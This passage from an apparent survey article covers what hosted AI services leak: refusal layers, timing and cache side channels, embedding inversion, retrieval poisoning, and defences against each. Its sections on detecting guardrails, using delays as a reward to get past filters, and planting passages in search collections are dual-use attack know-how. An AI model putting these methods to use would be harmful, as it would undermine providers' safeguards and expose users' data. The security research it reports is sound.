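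Providers can also scan training data for malicious content before a fine-tuning job starts. This works poorly against prompt injection because the output an attacker wants may look harmless, such as a wrong total. Labunets and colleagues also note that attackers can disguise the data they upload.

OpenAI had raised its own minimum learning rate around January 2025, while the same researchers were testing GPT-4 models. They hadn't sent the company a report and say they don't know why it made the change.

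### The services close

Fine-tuning through the Gemini API ended less than two months after Google's restrictions on the API took effect. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* attributes this to the retirement of Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 in May 2025, which left the API without a model that customers could tune. Google said it planned to bring the feature back and directed customers to Vertex AI, its platform for businesses.

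At least one customer received an email giving May 27 as the end date, according to *Inquiry About the Discontinuation of “Gemini 1.5 Flash 001 Tuning”*, a thread on Google's forum. Others seem to have had no warning. In another thread, *Gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning is not found for API version v1beta*, pranciskus reported that a tuned model had stopped working overnight, which broke a project. The model still appeared in the customer's list, but the interface returned an error whenever the program called it.

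Vertex AI, now part of Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, still offers fine-tuning. On November 20, 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Labunets and colleagues attacked models only through the Gemini API, so their success rates don't show how much the losses on this platform would help an attacker. The platform's customers have also faced model retirements. In April 2026, a developer asked in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* what to do about a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product. Google was due to shut that model down in June, and the developer could find no newer Gemini model to tune in its place.

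OpenAI's service had been much more widely used. OpenAI said that by April 2024, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. On May 7, 2026, the company told developers that it was winding the service down, in stages listed on its page of retired products. New customers lost access that day. Organizations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

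In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats. It also said that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. One developer guessed in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the company wanted to save money. Neither OpenAI's explanation nor Google's mentions security, and there is no evidence that the leak influenced either decision. Still, OpenAI's withdrawal will end access to the training loss for all users, including attackers.

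Some developers dispute that prompting is an adequate substitute for fine-tuning. One developer, who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters, wrote in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that prompts and retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt, weren't enough to keep a personality consistent. Another asked in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* whether the money they had spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

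OpenAI keeps tuned models running only until it shuts down their base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the removal date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The date for tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is January 14, 2027. A customer who tunes either one on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result, unless they can arrange dedicated capacity.

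The same models may stay available longer on other platforms. Microsoft (2026), which sells access to OpenAI's models on its platform, promised in February that tuned versions of GPT-4.1 would run for a year after training on that model ends. Sawers notes that businesses could also still tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, and that OpenAI's decision doesn't affect open models. Developers who tune an open model on their own computers see the loss on every example, and could calculate it themselves because they have the weights.

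## What do refusals, error messages and response times reveal?

When an interface returns neither logprobs nor a training loss, customers can still see refusals and measure response times. A hosted service can refuse a request at several points, and the wording, error code and delay often show where the refusal occurred.

### Three places to refuse

Suppose someone asks a bank's chatbot how to forge a signature. An input filter might recognize the request and block it before the model starts. If it doesn't, the model might decline in its own words, as its training taught it to. If the model goes ahead and answers, an output filter might catch the answer before the customer sees it. The customer learns nothing about forgery in any of these cases, but the replies tend to differ:

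| | Input filter | Model | Output filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | The same fixed message each time | Varies with the request | A fixed message, or an answer that breaks off |
| Status code | Often an error | Success | Success or an error |
| Delay | Short | Grows with the length of the refusal | About as long as a full answer, or until the cut-off |

The status code is a three-digit number that web services attach to every reply, with 200 meaning success. A model's refusal arrives with a 200 because the software handles it as a normal answer. The delays differ because an input filter can finish before the model starts writing, while an output filter has to wait for some text to check.

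These are only tendencies, because models differ in how they refuse, and a developer can make a guardrail return a 200 and "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", which a model might also write. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) tested whether someone sharing a physical machine with another user could tell from how long a job took that the model had refused that user's request. With one very small model, the method scored 95.5%, where guessing scores 50%. With Mistral 7B, the method didn't work, because the model refused only two of 22 forbidden requests and answered the rest at full length. With Llama 3.1 8B, refusals finished at least a minute and a half sooner than answers, but the method had trouble separating one reply from the next, and the only clean run did no better than chance.

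Some providers say which layer stopped a response, as Anthropic does when one of its classifiers cuts an answer off. An app built on the model may not pass that information on to its users, who then have to infer it.

### Why the layer matters

Attackers can search using only a verdict, though more slowly than with a score. They learn more if the reply also shows which layer refused. If nine attempts in ten fail, a reply of "blocked" or "allowed" carries about 0.47 bits of information on average. If the reply also identifies the layer, and each of the three layers accounts for a third of the refusals, it carries about 1.9 bits, four times as much.

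The layers also run in a fixed order, so which layer stopped a prompt serves as a rough score of how far it got. A prompt that the output filter stopped got further than one that the input filter stopped. This score has only a few levels, and it can mislead. A prompt might get past the input filter because the attacker has made it so vague that the model's answer would be useless to them.

Knowing which layer refused a request also helps an attacker decide what to change. The techniques for getting past a guardrail can differ substantially from those for getting past a model's training (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026, *Behind the Refusal*), so an attacker who can't tell the two apart may use many queries on the wrong one. Testers checking whether a guardrail works have the same problem. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many of the refusals credited to a guardrail are its own. It includes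 two text-only guardrails that never blocked an image request because the images never reached them.

### Telling guardrails from models

Hackett and Garraghan designed a method to detect guardrails from the outside, with no prior knowledge of the system. It compares the replies to harmless and malicious prompts, looking at status codes and other technical fields, wording, and timing. Mindgard, the security company that carried out the study with Lancaster University, reports in its summary *Behind the Refusal* (2026) that the researchers tested the method on 162 systems. These combined nine guardrails, six ways of reporting a block, and three models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

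The method detected the guardrail in every system that had one, using 40 queries each time, and found none in the control system, which had no guardrail. It also roughly identified the kinds of content each guardrail was meant to block. On 100 new prompts, it distinguished guardrail blocks from the model's own refusals with an average F1 score of 98%.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the refusals attributed to the guardrail that really came from it, and recall is the share of the guardrail's refusals that the method found. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

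F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A method can't get a high F1 score by identifying only the easy cases. Suppose 50 out of 100 refusals come from a guardrail. If the method attributes 50 refusals to the guardrail and is right about 49 of them, its precision, recall and F1 are all 98%. If it identifies only the 25 most obvious guardrail refusals and is right every time, its precision is 100% but its recall is 50%, which gives an F1 of 67%.

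Concealing one kind of evidence didn't hide the guardrails. A simpler method that used only status codes and other technical fields still detected 67% of them. Another method used a language model to assess the text of the replies and detected 86%, but it also reported guardrails in a third of the controls that had none. Timing was the least reliable of the three signals, because a model without a guardrail may also give shorter, and therefore faster, answers to malicious prompts.

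The researchers built the 162 systems from a limited set of parts, so the near-perfect results may not carry over to live products, where filters can overlap and developers can customize the messages. Still, the study shows that a polite, generic refusal doesn't conceal much by itself. *Peering Behind the Shield*, by Yang, Wu and colleagues, goes further and presents a method for identifying which guardrail an AI agent uses.

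### The filters around DALL-E

Timing was more informative for image generators, because their processing stages take very different amounts of time. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) studied DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, two OpenAI models that generate images from text. OpenAI had published little about their filters.

DALL-E 2 always rejected some words within a quarter of a second. It took longer to reject other prompts, and those times varied much more. Villa and colleagues concluded that it first checked prompts against a list of banned words, then ran a slower filter that probably assessed their meaning.

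In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the customer's description before it reaches the image model. DALL-E 3's fastest rejection took 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 seconds for DALL-E 2, which suggested that the rewriting happened before any filtering or that the first filter was slower. Most rejections came within five seconds, but a second, smaller cluster came at around 12.5 seconds, just after most successful pictures arrived. In those cases, DALL-E 3 had probably finished the picture before another filter rejected it.

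ChatGPT, which also offered DALL-E 3, made the stages easier to separate. Its web page received information that it never displayed, including the rewritten description and DALL-E's internal error messages, which let the researchers time the rewriting and the drawing separately. A threshold of 4.8 seconds distinguished the two stages with an F1 score of 99%. Among 40 errors, those mentioning the content policy came early, while all those reporting an unspecified problem came after the threshold. Villa and colleagues think the second message came from the image filter. If so, users could tell from the timing that the image filter had blocked their request, despite the vague message.

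The resulting map shows four places where a filter could act: the language model's own refusal, a check on the text, a check on the text's embedding, and a check on the finished picture. The researchers are confident about the order of these checks but not about how each filter works, which they partly inferred from earlier research and OpenAI's documents. They told OpenAI about the ChatGPT leak on October 19, 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later, but the researchers don't report a fix.

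Villa and colleagues say that an attacker could use response time as a reward to improve prompts step by step, since a longer wait roughly means that a prompt has passed more filters. Their timings show that this signal exists, but they didn't test such a search or measure how many queries it would save. The reward would also have been noisy on DALL-E 3, which sometimes rejected a prompt and then accepted an identical one.

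### Caches that other people fill

A reply's delay can also depend on what other customers have sent. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes keys and values, two lists of numbers per token that the model uses when it processes later tokens. In nearly all chat models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are also the same, so the server can save them the first time and reuse them the second, which is called prompt caching.

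Prompt caching saves a lot of work because developers often put the same long instructions before every question. A clinic's chatbot might have 3,000 tokens of instructions and 50 tokens of question, so after the first patient the server has to process only the 50. Some providers pass on part of the saving. Fahey (2026) notes in *CacheProbe* that OpenAI charged 90% less for cached tokens with its GPT-5 models. The server can reuse only the beginning that two prompts share, so if their first words differ, it can't reuse anything.

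The first token of a reply arrives sooner when the beginning of the prompt is in the cache. If each customer has a separate cache, customers can learn only about their own earlier prompts from the delay. If all customers share one, a fast reply to a prompt they have never sent means that somebody else recently sent one with the same beginning.

For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They found caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the cache shared by all customers was for an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organization, as both companies documented. The researchers used random letters as prompts, so they demonstrated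 the leak without reading anyone's data.

The timings also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without using the tokens after it. They showed that the beginning of a prompt was reused when the ending differed, which is possible only if the model works this way. Not all embedding models do, and OpenAI hadn't said whether its model did.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, OpenAI had fixed the embedding model's cache. The researchers also found that more than half of the services reported their own processing time, often in undocumented fields. Because these figures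 exclude network delays, they make cache hits easier to recognize, and the researchers advised providers not to send them.

In principle, an attacker could use response times from a server with a shared cache to refine guesses at another user's prompt. The more of the beginning they guess correctly, the more work the server skips and the sooner the first token arrives. Gu and colleagues couldn't make this practical. There may be thousands of possible next tokens, one wrong token keeps later ones from matching the cache, and the researchers couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess in the cache. OpenAI also counted hits only in blocks of 128 tokens, and only for prompts of more than 1,024 tokens, which hides small improvements almost completely.

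Laboratory attacks have done much better. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran one published attack against three open models on their own servers. It recovered the next piece of a private prompt 92% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters, 33% on one with 8 billion, and 6% on one with 1.8 billion. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so a cache hit saves more time and is easier to detect. But these tests gave the attacker a list of 467 candidates that included the right answer, a server that handled one request at a time, and a cache that matched single tokens. An attacker can't count on any of these advantages with a commercial service. The two papers are therefore compatible. The leak is real, but using it to recover an arbitrary prompt is much harder than using it to confirm a good guess.

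Customers can also end up sharing a cache when they go through an intermediary, even if the provider keeps a separate cache for each account. OpenRouter gives developers access to many providers' models through one account and passes their requests on under its own credentials, so all of its customers look like one organization to the provider. In late 2025 Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. All three kept accounts apart when Fahey used them directly, but through OpenRouter one account's prompts produced cache hits for another. This happened every time with Groq and in 4.8% of requests with OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when customers had OpenRouter use their own credentials with the provider.

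Groq and OpenAI exposed this through a count in their replies rather than through timing. The count, included for billing, is the number of prompt tokens that came from the cache. Token counts seldom help an attacker, but this one does, and it has no noise. *KeyPooling* (2026) uses the same count to study other intermediaries because network delays don't affect it. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after Fahey sent an invitation to view it.

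Response times can reveal information even to someone who never queries the model. McDonald and Bar Or showed in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that someone watching encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider, can often infer the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of the data packets. They tested 28 models and, for many of them, could identify 5% to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, with no false alarms. Providers have introduced some initial countermeasures, but none of the three that the researchers evaluated gave complete protection. The leak compromises users' privacy, but it doesn't help the observer optimize inputs, because the observer doesn't choose them.

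### What random delays achieve

Adding a random delay to each reply, known as jitter, gives limited protection against timing leaks because an attacker who can repeat a measurement can average out the randomness.

Suppose one kind of reply takes 5 milliseconds longer than another on average, and the individual timings vary with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. A single pair of timings says almost nothing. But if the attacker collects *n* timings of each kind and compares the two averages, the uncertainty in the difference, called the standard error, is

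standard error = *σ* √(2/*n*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of one timing. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. Setting the gap *g* equal to two standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 8*σ*² / *g*² = 8 × 50² / 5² = 800.

Now the provider adds a random delay of between 0 and 100 milliseconds. This adds 100²/12, or about 833, to the existing variance of 2,500, so the attacker needs 8 × 3,333 / 25, or about 1,067, timings of each kind. That is only a third more than before, and customers wait an average of 50 milliseconds longer.

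| Random delay | Standard deviation of a timing | Timings needed of each kind | Average extra wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 ms | 800 | 0 ms |
| Up to 100 ms | 58 ms | 1,067 | 50 ms |
| Up to 520 ms | 158 ms | About 8,000 | 260 ms |

The size of the gap matters even more than the noise. With a gap of 100 milliseconds and no added delay, the formula gives two timings of each kind. DALL-E 3's early and late rejections were several seconds apart, so jitter of a tenth of a second would have made no practical difference.

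An attacker can also compare minimum response times instead of averages. Villa and colleagues point out that a late filter has a higher minimum response time than an early one, and random delays don't change that. But the calculation assumes that the attacker can repeat the measurement under the same conditions, which is usually easier with a refusal than with a cache. Villa and colleagues suggest making repeated measurements harder for refusals too, by storing rejected inputs for a while and rejecting them immediately if they are resubmitted.

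### What fixed delays cost

With padding, the provider delays fast replies until they take as long as slow ones. If every reply took exactly the same time, an attacker could learn nothing from response times, however many they measured.

Villa and colleagues propose delaying each refusal until a time drawn at random from the range that successful requests usually take. For DALL-E 3, a refusal that takes a second or two would then take 10 or 15 seconds, which would annoy people whose harmless prompts tripped a filter. A delay also can't speed up a refusal that already takes longer than the chosen time. Another option is to run every filter after the model has finished. Villa and colleagues mention a competition with 163 teams that was set up this way, where response times were no use for working out the defences. But the provider then pays to generate a full answer to every request it refuses.

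Yan and Zhang measured how much padding delays replies that use a cache. On the model with 1.8 billion parameters, a hit normally produced its first token after about 44 milliseconds. When they padded every hit on a sensitive prompt to look like a miss, it took 476 milliseconds, nearly 11 times as long. The added delay varied a good deal with the model and set-up. On Llama 3 8B, padding raised the wait from 149 to 417 milliseconds in one test and from 25 to 87 in another. The provider's processors still skip the repeated work, but the customer loses the faster reply.

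Padding adds a lot of delay, partly because misses don't all take the same time. If the provider padded hits only to the average miss time, an attacker could still recognize a very slow reply as a miss. Yan and Zhang therefore pad hits to a time that about 97% of misses don't exceed, plus a safety margin. They also tried imitating the whole range of miss times, which cut the average added delay in one test from 35 milliseconds to 10. A classifier could then rank a random hit and a random miss correctly 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the first method and 50% for guessing. Even the first method leaks slightly, by their estimate up to 0.06 bits per query. The provider also has to delay the whole answer by the same amount, because if it holds back only the first token, the next few arrive with it in a burst.

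Yan and Zhang's proposed system, Mirage, is designed to avoid most of this delay by padding only when someone seems to be guessing. It counts how many different continuations follow the same sensitive beginning within a short time. In the first Llama test, an ordinary first visitor got a reply in 150 milliseconds, while requests during an attack took 418 milliseconds. The published attacks then succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. However, Mirage has to be able to tell users apart. When it kept one count for everybody, it misclassified a stream of legitimate users as an attacker and padded 93% of their requests. Separate counts reduced that to zero, but this was shown only in a simulation.

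The alternative is to give each customer a separate cache, and researchers disagree about how much this slows responses. Gu and colleagues expected it to preserve most of the benefit of caching, because different organizations rarely send prompts that begin identically. Yan and Zhang found that it raised the typical wait on their largest model by about 45%. When 64 customers shared the same long beginning on a nearly full server, the wait was 1.86 seconds with separate caches, 0.61 with Mirage and 0.54 with no defence. But Yan and Zhang chose workloads in which everyone shares a beginning, the worst case for separate caches. *Isonomy* (2026) aims to isolate every request at nearly the speed of full sharing. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all used separate caches for each organization when Fahey tested them, which suggests that they found the slowdown acceptable.

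## What do embedding services reveal?

An embedding contains far more detail than a refusal or a delay. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns each passage into 1,536 numbers, and Mistral's mistral-embed produces 1,024. Customers pay for these numbers, so the provider can't leave them out of the reply as it can with logprobs.

Developers mostly use embeddings for search. A company embeds each of its documents once and stores the embeddings in a vector database. When someone asks a question, the software embeds it and finds the documents with the closest embeddings. Many chatbots then paste those documents into a language model's prompt, so anyone who can get a document retrieved can influence the answer.

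### Similarity as a score

For two embeddings **a** and **b**, the cosine similarity is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The top of the fraction is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors' numbers position by position and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the question "How do I reset my password?" had the embedding (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1.

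| Document | Embedding | Inner product with the question | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password help page | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Advertisement | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Advertisement, reworded | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Advertisement with a longer vector | (2, 0) | 1.20 | 0.60 |

If the search engine shows only the best match by cosine similarity, the help page appears both before and after the rewording, so an advertiser who sees only the results can't tell that the rewording helped. With access to the embeddings, the advertiser would see the similarity rise from 0.60 to 0.80. An embedding service is therefore a score oracle for anyone who wants a document to be retrieved, provided that the search engine uses the same embedding model.

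The last row matters for search engines that rank by inner product, because a long vector can rank highly even if its direction doesn't closely match the query's. The providers OpenAI and Cohere return vectors of length 1, for which inner product and cosine similarity are equal.

### Planted documents

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested what an attacker could achieve by adding documents to a collection open to the public, such as Wikipedia. They optimized short passages to resemble a large set of practice questions, added them to about 2.7 million real passages, and counted how many new questions returned a planted passage in the top 20 results. With Contriever, an open retrieval model, a single planted passage appeared for 84% of the questions. Other models were less vulnerable, but when 500 passages were planted,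 less than 0.02% of the collection, at least one appeared in the top 20 for at least half of the questions on every model in that test.

The researchers had the models' weights, so their results don't show how well an attacker would do with similarity scores alone. The passages were also specific to one model, succeeding less than 0.5% of the time on a closely related model and never on a model from a different family. They had no effect on BM25, an older search method that matches keywords.

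The planted passages had two giveaways. They were gibberish, which a small language model could distinguish from real text almost perfectly, and their vectors were unusually long. Zhong and colleagues tried limiting the length of vectors in Contriever:

| Limit on vector length | Questions with a correct passage in the top 20 (no attack) | Questions with a planted passage in the top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
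| None | 56.7% | 99.4% |
| 1.75 | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| Length ignored (cosine similarity) | 49.8% | 0.0% |

A cap of 1.75 on vector length nearly eliminated the problem but lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues caution that passages aimed at a narrower range of questions may be harder to catch this way. The cap also has no effect if all vectors already have a length of 1.

Filtering out gibberish is no longer enough either. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a 79.3% success rate at getting planted documents into the top ten search results. The planted documents made up 0.069% of a collection of five million, or about 3,450 documents. Simple filters didn't stop them. The best protection combined checks on the search results with limits on how much any one document could affect the language model's answer.

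*ProGRank* (2026) notes that attackers can weaken many existing defences by adapting to them. The choice of retrieval model still matters, since *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found large differences in robustness between models when the attacker had their weights. Defences can also hide good documents, so *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) measures how much each defence reduces the success of both attacks and ordinary searches.

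### Recovering text from its embedding

Text can be recovered from its embedding, which is called embedding inversion. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with Vec2Text, a system that guesses the text, embeds the guess with the same model, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. Some companies store embeddings instead of text on the assumption that nobody can read them, which is therefore unsafe.

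In one example, the hidden sentence described Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but the wrong year and town, and its cosine similarity to the original was 0.85. The second guess had the right year and profession, and its similarity was 0.99. The fourth guess matched the original exactly.

Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about two dozen words) word for word from embeddings produced by GTR, an open model. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 61% of passages that length, but only 8% of passages about 81 tokens long. It also recovered 89% of the full names in 32-token extracts from hospital notes, where invented names stood in for the patients' real ones.

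Embedding each guess made a large difference. Vec2Text recovered 52% of passages exactly after 50 rounds of correction, using a less thorough search than the one that reached 92%. A version that couldn't embed its guesses recovered 4%.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li et al., 2025) repeated the main test on GTR and got 94%. Recovery worked best on texts of the length used in training. The paper also tested passwords from a 2015 leak, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. From OpenAI's embeddings, the attack recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "mafia4", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, but it recovered none from GTR's.

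In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the same approach to newer commercial models. They used 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how many they recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
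| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical records, and may have been easier to recover because many follow the same pattern. The percentages also depend heavily on the test. Morris and colleagues had recovered 92% of texts from GTR, while the newer study recovered at most 15%, using only five rounds of correction. So the newer figures are not an upper limit on recovery, and they don't show that OpenAI's model would be the easiest to invert by every method.

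An attacker may not need to recover a text's exact words to learn something from its embedding. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) developed a method for reconstructing text from embeddings without training a new system for each embedding model. They tested it on the openings of emails from the energy company Enron. A language model judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions leaked something about the original, depending on the embedding model, though any amount of information counted. Still, a garbled reconstruction of one congratulatory email included both the promotion and the new job title.

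As texts get longer, their reconstructions lose the exact wording faster than the subject. *Rep2Text* (2025) found this pattern in language models' internal representations, which are similar to embeddings but don't come from an embedding service. At 256 tokens, the reconstructions lost most of the exact wording but usually kept the general topic.

Medical text has given mixed results. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) recovered almost nothing from raw clinical notes, scoring 0.009 out of 1 for overlap with the original. It attributes this to training the recovery model on Wikipedia-style text. But Morris and colleagues also trained on Wikipedia and recovered most of the names, so another difference probably contributed, perhaps the length of the notes.

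### Embeddings from an unknown model

These methods all need access to the model that produced the embeddings. Someone who steals a vector database may not know which model that was, and different models give the same text completely different numbers.

The relationships between texts are more consistent across models than the coordinates are. If two unlabeled maps show the same cities but one is rotated, the coordinates differ but the distances between cities don't, so a reader could match the cities. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) used this idea to translate embeddings from one model's space into another's, without access to the first model or any text with known embeddings from both.

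Each translation was tested by searching for the text's true embedding among 8,192 candidates. On texts like those in training, the candidate closest to the translation was the right one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, the rate ranged from 1% to 100%. Rates were highest for pairs of models with the same underlying design, whose embeddings were often similar enough to match without translation.

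The researchers could then apply an inversion method to the translated embeddings. For some pairs of models, a language model classified the output as revealing information about as many as 80% of 50 sampled emails. The reconstructions were imperfect, but some contained names, dates and financial details.

The method needs many embeddings from the unknown model. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92% with a million embeddings, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000, so a small stolen database may be much harder to translate. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same translation with simpler, linear transformations.

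### Noise and rounding

Noise can disrupt inversion without ruining search. Suppose an embedding has 768 numbers and a length of 1, and the provider adds random noise with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.01 to each number. Together, these changes move the vector by about

*σ* √768 = 0.01 × 27.7 = 0.28,

more than a quarter of its length. That is enough to confuse a system trained on exact vectors. But the noise points in a random direction, so the inner product with any particular question changes by only about *σ*, or 0.01. Search results change places only if they were nearly tied.

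Morris and colleagues measured both effects using GTR. NDCG@10 scores the top ten search results from 0 to 1, with more weight on good results near the top. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases the reconstruction shares with the original.

| Noise (*σ*) | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Text recovery (BLEU) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
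| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise at a level of 0.01 lowers search quality by 2% and seems to protect well against Vec2Text, which was trained on clean embeddings. Morris and colleagues warned that a system trained on noisy embeddings might do better. Zhang and colleagues found that their method recovered about as many words at 0.01 as at 0.001. Noise of 0.1 hindered it but also makes the embeddings useless for search.

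Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a system to remove the noise before recovering the text. An attacker with a stolen database has only one noisy copy of each embedding, so they can't average repeated replies. The system still raised BLEU by about 154% compared with Vec2Text on noisy embeddings. If noise had reduced BLEU to 10, a 154% increase would raise it to about 25, still far below the score without noise. Noise that leaves search intact can therefore hide much of the wording, but it doesn't reliably hide the content.

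Rounding is simpler because the provider doesn't have to choose a noise level. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number to 8 bits, which allows at most 256 different values. Across five collections, search quality fell by no more than 2%, while BLEU fell by 24% to 68%. But the recovery models were trained on unrounded embeddings, so the test has the same weakness as the early tests of noise.

*Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) found that six embedding models kept most of their search quality even with coarser rounding, down to 4 bits per number. A model trained to account for rounding kept more of its quality than conventional models did, and its advantage grew with the size of the collection being searched.

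Customers can also transform embeddings before sending them to a search provider. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) reports that this cut BLEU from about 52 to between 0.8 and 4, while reducing search recall (the share of relevant documents found) by only about 1%.

### Returning only the results

A company that runs its own search engine can keep the embeddings on its server and return only the matching documents. This doesn't reduce search quality, and it gives customers no embeddings to invert. Someone trying to plant a document can still check whether it appears in the results, but can no longer see how close it came. Some services, such as identity checks that compare one face with a whole database, have to release similarity scores. *ScoreShield* (2026) studies adding noise to those scores instead of to the embeddings.

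Returning only results doesn't protect against someone who can observe the server, even if the embeddings are encrypted. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) considers an observer who sees only which records each search returns, without scores or rankings. Records that often appear together are probably about similar things, so the observer can gradually work out how the collection is organized.

A company that sells embeddings can't take this approach without withdrawing its product. It could limit how many embeddings each customer gets, but the limit would have to be very low. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million passages of 70 tokens cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices. An ordinary business with a large archive might need that many embeddings.

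In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the best embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300 by training small open models on the embeddings the services returned. The copies reached about 89% of the originals' average score on a standard set of search tests. When the copy of Cohere's model embedded only the questions and the original embedded the documents, the score was 98% of the original's. The copy can therefore be used in place of the service to judge whether a document is close to a question.

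Withholding embeddings doesn't help if the target search engine uses an open-weight model, because an attacker can run the same model and compute the same similarities. It helps more if the model is private. Planted passages transferred poorly between models in 2023, and Vec2Text recovered far less text when it couldn't embed its guesses. But a private model is still incomplete protection, since Jha and colleagues extracted information from embeddings without any access to the original model.

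A provider that stopped selling embeddings would also lose customers, often to open models. Tamber and colleagues point out that a model built on BERT base, a small open language model, scored 55.1 on search tests, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's. These customers would lose little search quality, and attackers would have the weights of the model they were targeting.

For most companies, restricting access to stored embeddings is more useful than withholding new ones. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the original text. That includes making sure deleted embeddings are erased. *Ghost Vectors* found that embeddings marked as deleted in a vector database could remain on the disk, where someone who broke into the storage could retrieve them.

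## How much does hiding the scores slow an attacker down?

Most of providers' fixes, such as restricting logprobs or averaging the training loss over a batch, weaken the signal attackers receive but don't remove it. How much a fix helps depends on how many more queries an attacker then needs. Information theory can set a minimum for that number for some attacks, and experiments give rough figures for others.

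### Bits per query

One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely outcomes, so singling out one of that many possibilities means resolving 20 bits of uncertainty. If a yes-or-no question has a probability *x* of "yes", the uncertainty in bits is the binary entropy,

*h*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*),

which is 1 when the odds are even and close to 0 when the answer is nearly certain.

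Bits per query is the mutual information between a reply and the fact an attacker wants to know. In plain words, it is how much one reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about that fact, averaged over all the replies that might come back. With *T* for the fact, *Z* for the reply and *H* for uncertainty,

*I*(*Z*; *T*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *Z*),

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains after the reply.

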